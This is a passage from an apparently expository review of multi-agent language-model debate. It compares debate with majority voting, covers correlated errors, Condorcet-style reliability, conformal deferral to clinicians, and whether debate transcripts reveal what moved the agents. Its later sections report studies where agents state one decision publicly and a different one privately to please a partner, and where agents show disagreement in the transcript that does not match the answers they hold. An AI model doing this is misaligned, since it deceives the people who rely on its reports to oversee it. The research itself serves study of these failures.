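| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied answers, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |

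Both changes lifted debate above the vote, but the vote used only five answers per question. The five-round debates used 25, and the varied versions also sampled extra answers at the start. The vote also came from untrained models, which further complicates the comparison. The last row is a better test of confidence because its agents also learned to combine their peers' answers but earned no reward for calibration. Confidence added about two points over those agents for Qwen and less than one for Llama.

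Simply telling agents to think differently seems to lower accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues gave agents personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and compared these teams with plain debates of the same size. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on school maths, exam and common-sense questions. Teams with the most varied personas lost less, so most of the harm came from using personas at all. Sampling the answers in a vote at different temperatures made no measurable difference.

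### Training agents on their own debates

An agent that can criticise solutions has information that a count of answers leaves out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, add this to the neutral model. After reading its peers, each agent makes a private critique of their solutions and adds the result to its counts. Write p for the agent's belief in the right answer, S for the sum of its counts, and C for the total weight of the new evidence from peers and critique. Then

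average new belief = p + δ/(S + C)

Here δ, the critique's advantage, is how much more weight the critique gives the right answer than it would if it just repeated the agent's current belief.

Suppose an agent has counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 against it, reads five answers, and makes a critique worth two counts. If the critique matches the agent's belief of 0.6, it puts 1.2 counts on the right answer, so δ is zero and the average belief doesn't change. If it puts 1.8 there, δ is 0.6 and the average belief rises by 0.6/(5 + 7), or 0.05. The same δ in the next round adds only about 0.03, because the agent has already accumulated more evidence. A critique that favours plausible mistakes makes δ negative, and belief in the right answer falls.

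To increase δ, Liu and colleagues trained models on disagreements among their own solutions:

1. The model writes eight solutions to a maths problem. The software keeps only problems on which some solutions are right and others wrong.
2. In the more successful version, the software picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. It shuffles their order so that the model can't learn to prefer whichever comes first.
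3. The model reads both and solves the problem again, several times.
4. Each right answer, from either stage, earns a reward of +1, and each wrong answer earns −1.

The comparison models trained on the same maths problems but without the debate stage. Liu and colleagues then tested teams of five copies of the same model on four maths benchmarks. The copies gave their opening answers and then debated for one round.

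| Average accuracy (%) | Vote on opening answers | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary training | 32.8 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, self-debate training | 34.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 52.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, self-debate training | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-debate training | 56.7 | 61.6 |

Debate barely helped the larger two models after ordinary training but clearly helped them after self-debate training. However, the vote in this table used five answers and the debate ten. Larger votes by the trained Qwen3-8B averaged 65.0%, compared with 61.6% for its debate. Those votes counted 32 answers on three of the four benchmarks, far more than the debate produced, so this comparison favours voting. On the fourth benchmark, a vote of only four answers scored 88.4% and the debate 88.2%. Without a vote that uses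 about as much compute as the debate on all four benchmarks, it is unclear whether the trained agents should debate or just vote.

### Proposing an answer and recognising it

A vote can miss the right answer because no agent proposed it or because the agents who did were outnumbered, as A is in the concert problem. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call the share of questions with this second kind of failure the recoverable headroom. Compared with a vote on the opening answers,

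gain from debate = answers recovered + answers newly found − right votes overturned

where each term is a share of all questions. Varied opening answers can increase the headroom, but agents still have to recognise the right answer to recover it.

In one test, four variants of the model Qwen3-4B debated 300 exam questions. An opening vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%, so always choosing a right answer when an agent had proposed one would have added 11.7 points. Debate raised accuracy to 76.3%, a net gain of about a third of that. After five rounds, at least one agent still had the right answer on only 76.3% of the questions. On many of the others, the agents had abandoned a right answer that one of them had proposed.

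Agents can recognize a correct answer more easily when the question provides a way to test it. In the concert problem, an agent only has to add 20% to a proposed answer and see whether the result is 48. The same is true of logic puzzles. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) includes one in which each of four people is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Exactly one is a spy, so there are 32 ways to assign the roles. An agent may have to try many of them to find the right one, but it can check a proposed assignment just by comparing it with the puzzle's four statements.

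Agents have no such test for a question about the birth year of an obscure poet. If one agent answers 1871 and another 1874, each can explain why its date sounds plausible, but neither can derive the answer from the question. An agent asked to check its date draws on the same training that produced the date. Reliable confidence scores or access to a reference work could help, but further argument probably won't.

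During debate, the average agent's accuracy on Wu and colleagues' puzzles rose from 35% to 77% with four people in the puzzle and from 23% to 45% with eight. The reported gain for the team's answer is even larger, from 17% to 69% in the four-person puzzles, but it is harder to interpret because the opening vote was right less often than the average agent, and a stronger model could break ties after the debate. The agents discussed the people in each puzzle one at a time, which took far more computation than the opening vote. Wu and colleagues didn't test a vote that used the same amount of computation as the debate.

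Zhao and colleagues tested more directly whether agents recognise good reasoning. For each combination of two models and two benchmarks, they took 50 saved debates in which agents had proposed both right and wrong answers. They changed only the messages from peers, keeping the question, the agent's first response and the candidate answers the same. Three short messages supporting the right answer raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average, but an agent that simply follows others would also improve.

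The stronger evidence comes from messages that gave reasoning but no answer. In all four combinations, sound reasoning raised the odds of the right answer by a larger factor than equally long unsound reasoning lowered them. These agents responded at least partly to the quality of the reasons, which agents in the neutral model cannot do.

Zhao and colleagues also compared plain debate with a vote of 20 answers, roughly the number produced in the debate, though debating agents also read extra text. With Qwen3-4B, debate scored 74.8%, compared with 71.6% for the vote. With OLMo-3-7B, another small model, debate scored 60.1%, compared with 58.2% for the vote.

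Most of debate's lead over the vote with Qwen came from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Across the other seven question sets, debate led by 0.8 points on average. The morality scores are also unstable. The same kind of debate averaged 67.7% on those questions in five later runs, but Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the vote.

With both models, debate beat the vote by more than three points on hard science questions but lost to it on the competition maths benchmark MATH500. This doesn't fit the idea that debate helps most when answers are easy to check, as in maths. Qwen had little room to improve because its vote was already right on 92% of the maths problems. But OLMo's vote missed right answers that its agents had proposed on 3 to 6% of the problems, and debate was still less accurate than the opening vote. Even when an answer is easy to check, agents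 still have to check it correctly.

### Mixed teams and unequal roles

Two different models are less likely to make the same mistakes than two copies of one model, so each may notice errors the other misses. Vamosi and Forkert paired Qwen3-32B with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. The hardest questions were counterfactual, such as whether a student who drank coffee before an exam would have scored lower without it. One model answered, and the other looked for flaws in its reasoning. If they disagreed, each could reply once more.

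| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, all questions | 78.03 | 87.45 |
| Qwen3, all questions | 84.16 | 89.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1, counterfactual questions | 67.94 | 80.04 |
| Qwen3, counterfactual questions | 71.53 | 80.35 |

The models still disagreed at the end on only 148 questions, too few to explain the gap between their final scores. The scores therefore probably cover different sets of questions, depending on which model spoke first.

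DeepSeek gained more than nine points partly because it had a stronger partner. Qwen3's gain of five points is more impressive, because its partner was weaker and contributed poorly to the discussion, where 23% of DeepSeek's messages were no longer than 100 characters. Debate corrected 577 wrong first answers that a model had given with more than 90% confidence. However, Vamosi and Forkert compared debate only with each model's first answer, so a vote among several answers from Qwen3 might have achieved some of the same gain with a similar amount of computation.

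In Ferreira and colleagues' tests, debate among different models narrowly lost to a vote of equal size, even though these mixed teams often corrected a wrong opening majority. They did so 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams made up of copies of one model. A vote among different models already benefits from the fact that they make different mistakes, so even frequent corrections may not give debate an advantage.

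Mixing different models also can't make up for weak ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests on logic puzzles, the strength of the models mattered most, and mixing models brought modest gains when strong ones were present. Neither a second pass through the discussion nor showing agents one another's confidence had a clear effect. Those confidence scores were the models' own untrained estimates, so this result doesn't conflict with the gains from calibrated confidence.

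The stronger models were better at resisting a wrong majority. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved to the right answer in 34.4% of such cases, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 3.6%.

If agents differ in ability or information, equal influence may not be the best arrangement. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, give one agent the final say and consult others only when it seems unsure:

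1. A leader answers alone. The software looks at the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and stops if they show little uncertainty.
2. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it.
3. If the leader still seems unsure, a supporter offers help and the leader revises again. The software can then call on an agent in the role of an expert.

The neutral model no longer applies, because the leader reads its supporters' answers but the group doesn't all revise together. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, since a leader can follow bad advice. Yoa and colleagues prove a gain by assuming that a supporter sometimes has the right answer, that seeing it helps the leader, and that the leader loses nothing on average when no supporter is right.

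The probabilities were a useful guide to when help was needed. On MATH500, answers were right 85.5% of the time when the model gave every part of its answer a probability of at least 0.99, and 50.9% when it gave at least one part a probability below 0.5. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the design was more accurate and much cheaper than a vote.

| Method, MATH500 | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
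| One agent | 80.0 | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4 | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8 | 11,800 |
| Leader with supporters | 87.2 | 1,100 |
| Vote among five runs of leader with supporters | 88.0 | 5,400 |

The second and last rows compare voting with and without discussion, using nearly the same number of tokens. Discussion led by 1.6 points, or eight questions out of 500, which could be chance. The token savings are much clearer, since a single run of the leader design matched the vote of seven with about a fifth of the tokens. With GPT-4.1-mini, the leader design again matched or slightly beat the vote on three maths benchmarks, with similar savings. Yoa and colleagues' main comparisons didn't include a leader that reconsiders alone when unsure, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the supporters.

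## What agreement says about being right

Even if debate rarely beats a simple vote, the agreement it produces could still help people judge which answers to trust. A unanimous answer should raise someone's confidence less if the agents would often all make the same mistake. It should also count for less if they agreed only after reading one another's answers, because those answers are no longer separate evidence.

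### How much three matching answers are worth

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote becomes more reliable as independent voters are added, provided each is right more than half the time. This result is now called Condorcet's jury theorem, and the same reasoning shows how much to trust a unanimous verdict.

Suppose three independent agents are each right 80% of the time. They are all right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. When they agree, they are therefore right with probability 0.512/0.520, or about 98.5%. In general, if each of K agents is right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p,

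probability that a unanimous answer is right = 1/(1 + (q/p)^K)

If the three agents split two to one, as in the concert problem, two opposing votes cancel out and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

If the agents always err together, they always agree, and their unanimous answer is right 80% of the time, so the second and third agents add nothing. Real agents fall somewhere between this case and full independence. In the next table, the agents all give the answer a single agent would have given on a certain share of questions, and answer independently on the rest. Each agent is still right 80% of the time.

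| Questions on which the agents act as one | How often they are unanimous | How often a unanimous answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 95.2% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 91.3% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 86.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 80.0% |

When the agents' errors overlap more, the agents agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. A user who sees only one unanimous answer can't tell which row applies.

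Language models that are wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer, which makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. If their errors were independent, agreement would be more convincing when there were more possible answers, because models that were wrong would often choose different ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither, so a team of strong models from different companies is less independent than it appears.

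Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes such a team is worth. Nine models labelled the same 1,000 or so items, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of votes:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

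All nine models were right on 290 items and all wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. In half of these shared failures, the models reported a contradiction that wasn't there, so they had a bias in common. Even if all nine chose the same wrong label on each of the 51 items, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 85% of the time. Unanimity is therefore useful evidence, but it falls far short of the near-certainty that nine independent votes would provide.

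### Why larger panels look more divided

If unanimity can mislead, disagreement can too. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, showed that adding independent agents makes the majority more reliable and also makes the panel more likely to look divided. They count a panel as visibly divided if at least two agents are on each side, so a lone dissenter is not enough. For K agents, with K at least 4, the probability of this is

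1 − p^(K−1)(Kq + p) − q^(K−1)(Kp + q)

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one agent is wrong and that at most one agent is right. For a panel of 14, the formulas give these results:

| Each agent is right | Majority is right | Panel is visibly divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77.1% | 99.2% |
| 70% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| 80% | 99.3% | 80.2% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 41.5% |

When agents are right 70% of the time, the smallest panel in which a visible split is at least as likely as a correct majority has 14 agents. When they are right 60% of the time, it has six. When they are right 80% of the time or more, a correct majority is more likely than a visible split at any panel size.

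The boundary is at 80% because near-unanimity and a wrong majority become less likely at about the same rate there as a large panel grows. Each extra agent multiplies the probability of near-unanimity by roughly p and that of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(pq). These factors are equal when p² = 4pq, or p = 4q, so each agent is right four times as often as it is wrong. Below that point, the probability of near-unanimity shrinks faster than the probability of a wrong majority.

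A split therefore doesn't mean that voting has failed, but its size matters. If 14 agents, each with 70% accuracy, divide eight to six, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% when the split isn't known. Users are right to trust a narrow majority less.

The result assumes a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, and agents that are independent and equally accurate on it. An average benchmark score can't be used in place of the accuracy on each question. If agents are 51% accurate on half the questions and 89% accurate on the other half, the average is still 70%, but a panel of 14 now has a correct majority (76.5%) more often than it has a visible split (73.2%).

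Sasahara and colleagues also simulated panels with correlated errors. With 14 agents at 70% accuracy, the stronger of the two correlations they tried reduced the share of visibly divided panels from 95% to 63%. The panel was unanimously wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million when errors were independent. If a panel disagrees less often than its accuracy predicts, its agents may therefore be making the same mistakes, although easy questions and unequal agents can also reduce disagreement.

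### Agreement before and after discussion

In all these calculations, the agents vote without seeing one another's answers. A medical study from November 2026 measured what happens to the value of agreement once they do. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, wanted to know whether agreement could help a system decide when to hand a question to a clinician, which researchers call deferral. For each question, the system made nine calls to a model:

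1. One call named three medical specialists suited to the question.
2. Three agents, each playing one specialist, analysed the question separately and voted.
3. One call summarised the three analyses in a short report.
4. Each agent read the report and voted again.
5. One call read the revised positions and gave the final answer.

The study tested three open models on 1,272 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 2,000 Vietnamese medical questions, all with four options. The table gives the results on the US questions.

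| | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous before discussion (%) | 81.2 | 90.3 | 55.8 |
| Unanimous after discussion (%) | 96.8 | 96.1 | 83.7 |
| Unanimous answers that were right, before (%) | 89.9 | 94.0 | 79.9 |
| Unanimous answers that were right, after (%) | 84.5 | 92.0 | 70.9 |
| Error detection score, before | 69.2 | 67.8 | 66.9 |
| Error detection score, after | 54.3 | 57.3 | 57.2 |

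The error detection score (AUROC) is the percent probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer had less agreement than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 50. On the Vietnamese questions, the score fell from 62–65 to 54–56.

Even the opening votes were far from independent. Qwen was right about 83% of the time when it answered a question once. Three independent agents with that accuracy would be right more than 99% of the time when unanimous, but Qwen's were right 89.9% of the time. Discussion then made agreement an even weaker sign of a correct answer, and the final answers were within a percentage point of the accuracy of a vote on the opening ones.

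When the agents were unanimous after discussion, their answer was more likely to be right if they had also agreed at the start. Those answers were right 81–94% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 58–63% when the agents had first split two to one. Both versions of the concert debate began with such a split. A user who knew about the split would have good reason to check the answer, though they still would not know which one was right.

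In the medical discussions, the lone dissenter switched to the majority's answer almost regardless of whether it was right. On the US questions, dissenters switched 59–72% of the time when they were right and 68–78% when they were wrong. Nguyen and colleagues used the recorded votes to simulate different behavior by the dissenters. If dissenters switched at the same rate whether right or wrong, the error detection score fell to 55–57. If only wrong dissenters switched, it stayed at 66–68, although the agents ended up unanimous about as often. Agreement can therefore rise without becoming less useful for detecting errors, as long as the agents that change their answers are the ones that were wrong.

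The loss matters when clinicians have limited time. Suppose they can check one question in five, and the system sends them the questions with the least agreement. With Qwen, 10.2% of the remaining answers were wrong when the system chose by the opening votes, and 15.5% when it chose by the votes after discussion. With no questions sent to clinicians, 16.7% were wrong, so the later votes were almost useless for choosing what to check.

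Using three different models didn't solve the problem. On the Vietnamese questions, a mixed team's unanimous answers were right 86.3% of the time before discussion and 73.5% after it, hardly better than the 72.7% for three copies of Qwen after discussion. Letting agents read the full analyses instead of a summary didn't restore agreement as a sign of correctness either.

A system can keep the information by recording the opening votes. It can also make fewer calls by skipping the discussion when those votes agree. This matched the accuracy of the full procedure to within 0.4 points and needed 4.5 to 7 calls per question instead of nine.

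The experiment used exam questions, not patients, and allowed only one round of discussion. The models were fairly small by late-2026 standards. Stronger models might be better at keeping a correct minority answer, which the simulation suggests would preserve the signal.

### When model reviewers read one another

Stronger models have shown a similar pattern in peer review, where there is no answer key. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. As in a real review, the models wrote separate reviews, considered the rebuttal and discussed the paper. Models then acted as the area chair, who recommends whether to accept the paper. Wei and colleagues compared each stage with the human record.

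Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did, but eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers, and their eight reviews combined missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

Discussion did not correct the shared errors. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), after the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

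In another test, nine models each decided whether to accept papers submitted to a conference. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conference based its decisions on them.

Human ratings are also a poor measure of a paper's quality. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, a large machine-learning conference, and found a correlation of only 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two. On one sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the average of two human ratings better than a third human did, with a correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.23. If human scores are this noisy, some of the errors that models appear to share may be errors in the scores they are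 all judged against. Comparing the models with human reviewers corrects for this only if the reviewers are judged against equally noisy scores.

A model may also disagree with human reviewers because its review is better. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat unusually good human reviews on every measure they could construct. In their main count of missed weaknesses, Wei and colleagues give models no credit for problems that only the models noticed. But good reviews can still repeat one another. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared human and AI reviews for ICLR 2026 and found that the AI reviews agreed too much with one another, both on the same paper and across papers. An editor might reasonably prefer an AI review to a human one but learn little from seven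 more AI reviews of the same paper.

### Turning a debate into a decision to act or defer

Users rarely know how correlated their agents' errors are. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, does not require this knowledge. It tests the whole debate system on questions with known answers and uses the results to set how much support an answer needs before the system can act on it.

*From Debate to Decision* applies the method to debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on multiple-choice questions:

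1. Choose the number of rounds and a tolerated error rate, α, such as 5%.
2. In each round, have every agent give a probability for each option. Average these to get the group's probability, P.
3. Run the debate on n practice questions. For each one, calculate the score 1 − P(right answer), which is high when the group gave the right answer little support.
4. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, s*.
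5. On a new question, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 − s*.
6. If one option remains, act on it. If several remain, send that shortlist to a person. If none remains, ask a person to review the whole question.

With 99 practice questions and an α of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. If that score is 0.70, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30. In a multiple-choice version of the concert problem, the agents might end with 60% on 38 and 35% on 40. A majority rule would return 38, which is wrong, but the conformal rule keeps both answers and leaves the choice to a person. If the agents instead ended with 90% on 38 and 8% on 40, the system would keep only 38 and act on that wrong answer.

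The right answer is guaranteed to be on the list at least 95% of the time if the new question comes from the same source as the practice questions. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the probability that it falls in the first 95 is at least 95%. This holds even if the agents' probabilities are inaccurate, but the lists will be longer.

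The error rate among the answers the system acts on can differ from the 5%. Suppose the right answer is missing from five of 100 lists, and the system acts on the 50 lists that contain a single option. If all five misses are among those 50, the system is wrong in 10% of the cases where it acts.

The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so the rule can do worse on one subject or on hard questions. It no longer holds if the new questions differ from the practice ones, for instance if they come from a later year's exam. It also requires the number of rounds to be fixed in advance. It does not cover a system that stops as soon as one option remains, because a wrong answer could then end the debate after any round.

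The agents ended in unanimous agreement on 4,020 of 4,158 exam questions in eight subjects, and 586 of those unanimous answers were wrong. Of the 1,963 questions on which the agents disagreed at the start, 23.9% ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. With α at 5%, the conformal rule produced a shortlist for 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also for 31.9% of the right ones. A person would therefore have to check about 39% of the unanimous answers. About 4% of the rest were wrong, compared with about 15% of all unanimous answers.

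These averages hide large differences between subjects. In law, the rule sent 97.5% of wrong unanimous answers to a person, but also 95.9% of right ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. In maths, it caught only 11.4% of wrong unanimous answers, though there were just 35 of them.

A much simpler rule, acting only when the group's top probability was at least 95%, did about as well. It caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and held back 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the person who has to decide.

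The length of the shortlists also suggests that discussion can add information in some subjects. Coverage stayed close to 95% throughout, while the average list in physics shrank from 2.09 options out of ten after the opening answers to 1.27 after the last round. In health, the average list grew from 3.73 to 4.13.

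## Whether the transcript shows what moved the agents

A vote shows how many agents gave each answer. A debate also leaves a transcript of what each agent wrote in each round, from which a person should be able to see why one answer won. The concert debate that ends on 40 seems to work this way. B reads A's solution, checks its own answer of 38 and changes to 40.

A reader can trust the transcript as an account of what moved the agents only if the agents' words match the answers they hold, the reasons they give are the ones that changed those answers, and they don't lose any important facts during the debate. Researchers have found problems with all three conditions.

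### Arguing without changing an answer

Qian had recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, debate 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The questions have no answer key, so the experiment measured whether agents changed their minds, not whether they were right. Each agent first chose an option alone and wrote a paragraph defending it. On every later turn, it replied to another agent, rated how far it agreed with that agent's message, and gave its current choice and position. The other agents saw only the reply. On each turn, the agent received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile one to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone.

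Qian then compared five measurements of the same debates. Most of the ranges below cover six kinds of team, with two or three members and different mixes of models.

| What Qian measured | Result |
| --- | --- |
| How far agents reported agreeing with the message they answered | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| How far their replies expressed agreement, as rated by another model | Same rating as the agent's own in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
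| How often agents changed their choice on a turn (pairs only) | 4.1–5.2% of turns |
| How likely two open models were to repeat the choice they already held | From 92.1% to 95.5% for one and from 96.3% to 96.9% for the other between turns |
| How often an agent's last choice was the same as its first | 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The tone instructions strongly affected how much disagreement appeared in the transcript, but the agents nearly always kept their opening choices. In one debate, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under hostile instructions, Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, and Inkling conceded both points. Someone skimming the exchange could think one agent had persuaded the other to change its answer, although both held the same answer throughout.

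Many of these agents probably had little to change their minds about. With no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4% of the messages they answered. They also didn't have to produce a joint answer. These two facts may explain why they moved so much less than agents that debate exam questions.

To test stronger opposition, Qian reran 300 exchanges in mixed pairs and privately ordered one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent leaned toward disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% without the order. But it changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% before. Readers of these transcripts would think the first agent sincerely disagreed, because the order doesn't appear in the text.

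An explicit concession was a better sign of a real change. When an agent strongly agreed with an opposing message, it switched options every time in the sampled GPT-5.6 debates and 55% of the time in mixed pairs, though neither kind of team had more than 20 such turns. In one case, Terra answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that people would ordinarily take the survey question to be about relationships and people's place in society, and Terra switched to "morally acceptable", citing that reading.

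The transcript did not show some of the influences on the agents. Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% when its prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% when the prompt also contained its own opening answer. Most of its commitment therefore came from having stated an answer, before much debate. Arguments weakened its support for its earlier reasons. When both agents leaned toward disagreement, it rated its earlier position 5.81 out of 7 after reading the other agent's argument, compared with 6.74 after reading filler of the same length, but its choice of option hardly changed.

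### What agents write when the others can't see it

An agent may also write one thing to the other agents and another in private. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, had two copies of a model debate for five rounds about whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. Before each public message, they asked the same agent for an off-the-record answer and told it that the other agent would never see this answer. They left the private answers out of all later prompts.

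In some debates, the prompt gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a past favour or a future grant, but contained no instruction to agree. In others, the added relationship supported the position the agent's role already favoured. The table compares the agent's public and private answers across ten models.

| | No added relationship | Relationship supports the agent's role | Relationship rewards agreement |
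| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public and private decisions differ (%) | 2.8 | 0.5 | 39.9 |
| Public and private texts contradict each other (%) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 19.4 |

The partner, which had no such reason to agree, made different public and private decisions only 0.6% of the time in the same debates. Adding a relationship to the prompt was therefore not enough to make the two decisions differ, because the agent also needed a reason to please its partner.

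When a past relationship rewarded agreement, agents' public and private decisions differed in 92.0% of cases for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85.3% for Grok 4, but only 9.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. In one debate about a promotion, the public transcript showed only an agent's support. In private, the agent explained that it had sided with the committee to "honor my sponsor's influence" and still considered the evidence for the promotion insufficient.

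Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues warn that the private answer is also written for an audience, just a different one, so it doesn't reveal what a model believes. A promise of confidentiality may lead the model to play a character with something to hide. But comparing the two answers does show that the public one depended on who would read it. Few peer debates give agents careers to protect, but designers often assign them roles, and a role can imply a relationship.

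### The same answer for incompatible reasons

An agent's words can match its answer and still misdescribe why the answer changed. Hao and colleagues found that agents often change their answers even when they reconsider alone, so an agent that credits another's argument might have changed its answer anyway. A transcript can't show whether it would have, because it records only one run of the debate.

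A transcript can at least show whether agents that agree on an answer give compatible reasons for it. In *The Consistency Illusion*, Wang and Yang give the example of a patient whose heart is beating dangerously slowly. Three agents correctly recommend the drug atropine but explain its effect differently. One writes that atropine stimulates a receptor that speeds up the heart, another that it blocks a receptor through which nerves slow the heart, and the third that it stops an enzyme from breaking down the nerves' chemical signal. The second explanation is correct. Stopping the enzyme would slow the heart further, so a doctor who relied on the third explanation could make a serious mistake with another patient.

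To measure how well the reasons fit together, Wang and Yang score each debate in four steps:

1. Take the agents that gave the majority answer and split their reasoning into steps.
2. Compare each step from one agent with every step from another. If a model trained to detect contradictions puts the probability of a conflict above 70%, the pair scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the similarity of the two steps in meaning, up to 1.
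3. Keep the best match for each step, then average over steps in both directions and over all pairs of agents.
4. Rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.

If an agent's three steps have best matches of 0.9, 0.7 and −1, the average is (0.9 + 0.7 − 1)/3 = 0.2, which rescales to 0.6. The contradiction rate is the share of steps whose best match is −1, so a step counts as contradictory only if it conflicts with everything the other agent wrote. In the atropine example, two agents could give conflicting mechanisms without having a step counted as contradictory if both also wrote that the drug speeds up the heart.

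Wang and Yang applied the measure to three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and 499 harder questions with more answer options (MedThink). The agents answered alone, then debated for one round. The table also includes a structured form of debate that Wang and Yang designed as a remedy.

| | Ordinary, before debate | Ordinary, after debate | Structured, before debate | Structured, after debate |
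| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradiction rate, MedQA (%) | 10.4 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| Contradiction rate, MedThink (%) | 14.4 | 5.4 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Similarity of reasons, MedQA | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.835 | 0.912 |
| Similarity of reasons, MedThink | 0.801 | 0.769 | 0.836 | 0.914 |

After ordinary debate, the agents contradicted each other less, but their reasons were also less alike. Wang and Yang suggest that agents drop or soften statements that others dispute, without adding shared reasons. If so, a reader would see less conflict in the transcript even though the agents' reasons have less in common.

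The fall in contradictions may not be real, because the measure left out the roughly 15% of questions that had no majority answer after ordinary debate, and these were probably among the hardest. If every excluded question counted as entirely contradictory, the rate after debate would be 18.2% on MedQA and 18.8% on MedThink, higher than the 10.8% and 16.1% among agents that voted without debating. That assumption is extreme, and when Wang and Yang instead gave the excluded questions the rate found among the agents that didn't debate, contradictions still fell, to 4.6% and 6.9%.

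The decline in shared reasoning is clearer on MedThink than on MedQA. Wang and Yang express it as an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, where 0.8 is conventionally large. Compared with independent voting, ordinary debate lowered the combined score by 0.08 on MedQA, which chance could explain, and by 0.30 on MedThink. With Llama 3.3 70B on 100 MedThink questions, it lowered the score by 1.32. The prompts may account for part of the decline. The opening prompt included the instruction to "think step by step", while the debate prompt included only instructions to use the other responses and give an answer. A general instruction to reason in steps still applied during the debate.

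### Making agents state their grounds

In the structured version, an agent has to divide its reasoning into labelled parts:

- A claim is a single medical statement that could be shown to be false.
- A ground is the named fact, mechanism or guideline that supports the claim.
- A stance says whether the agent agrees with, disagrees with or extends another agent's claim, and why. An agent that disagrees has to name a ground of its own.

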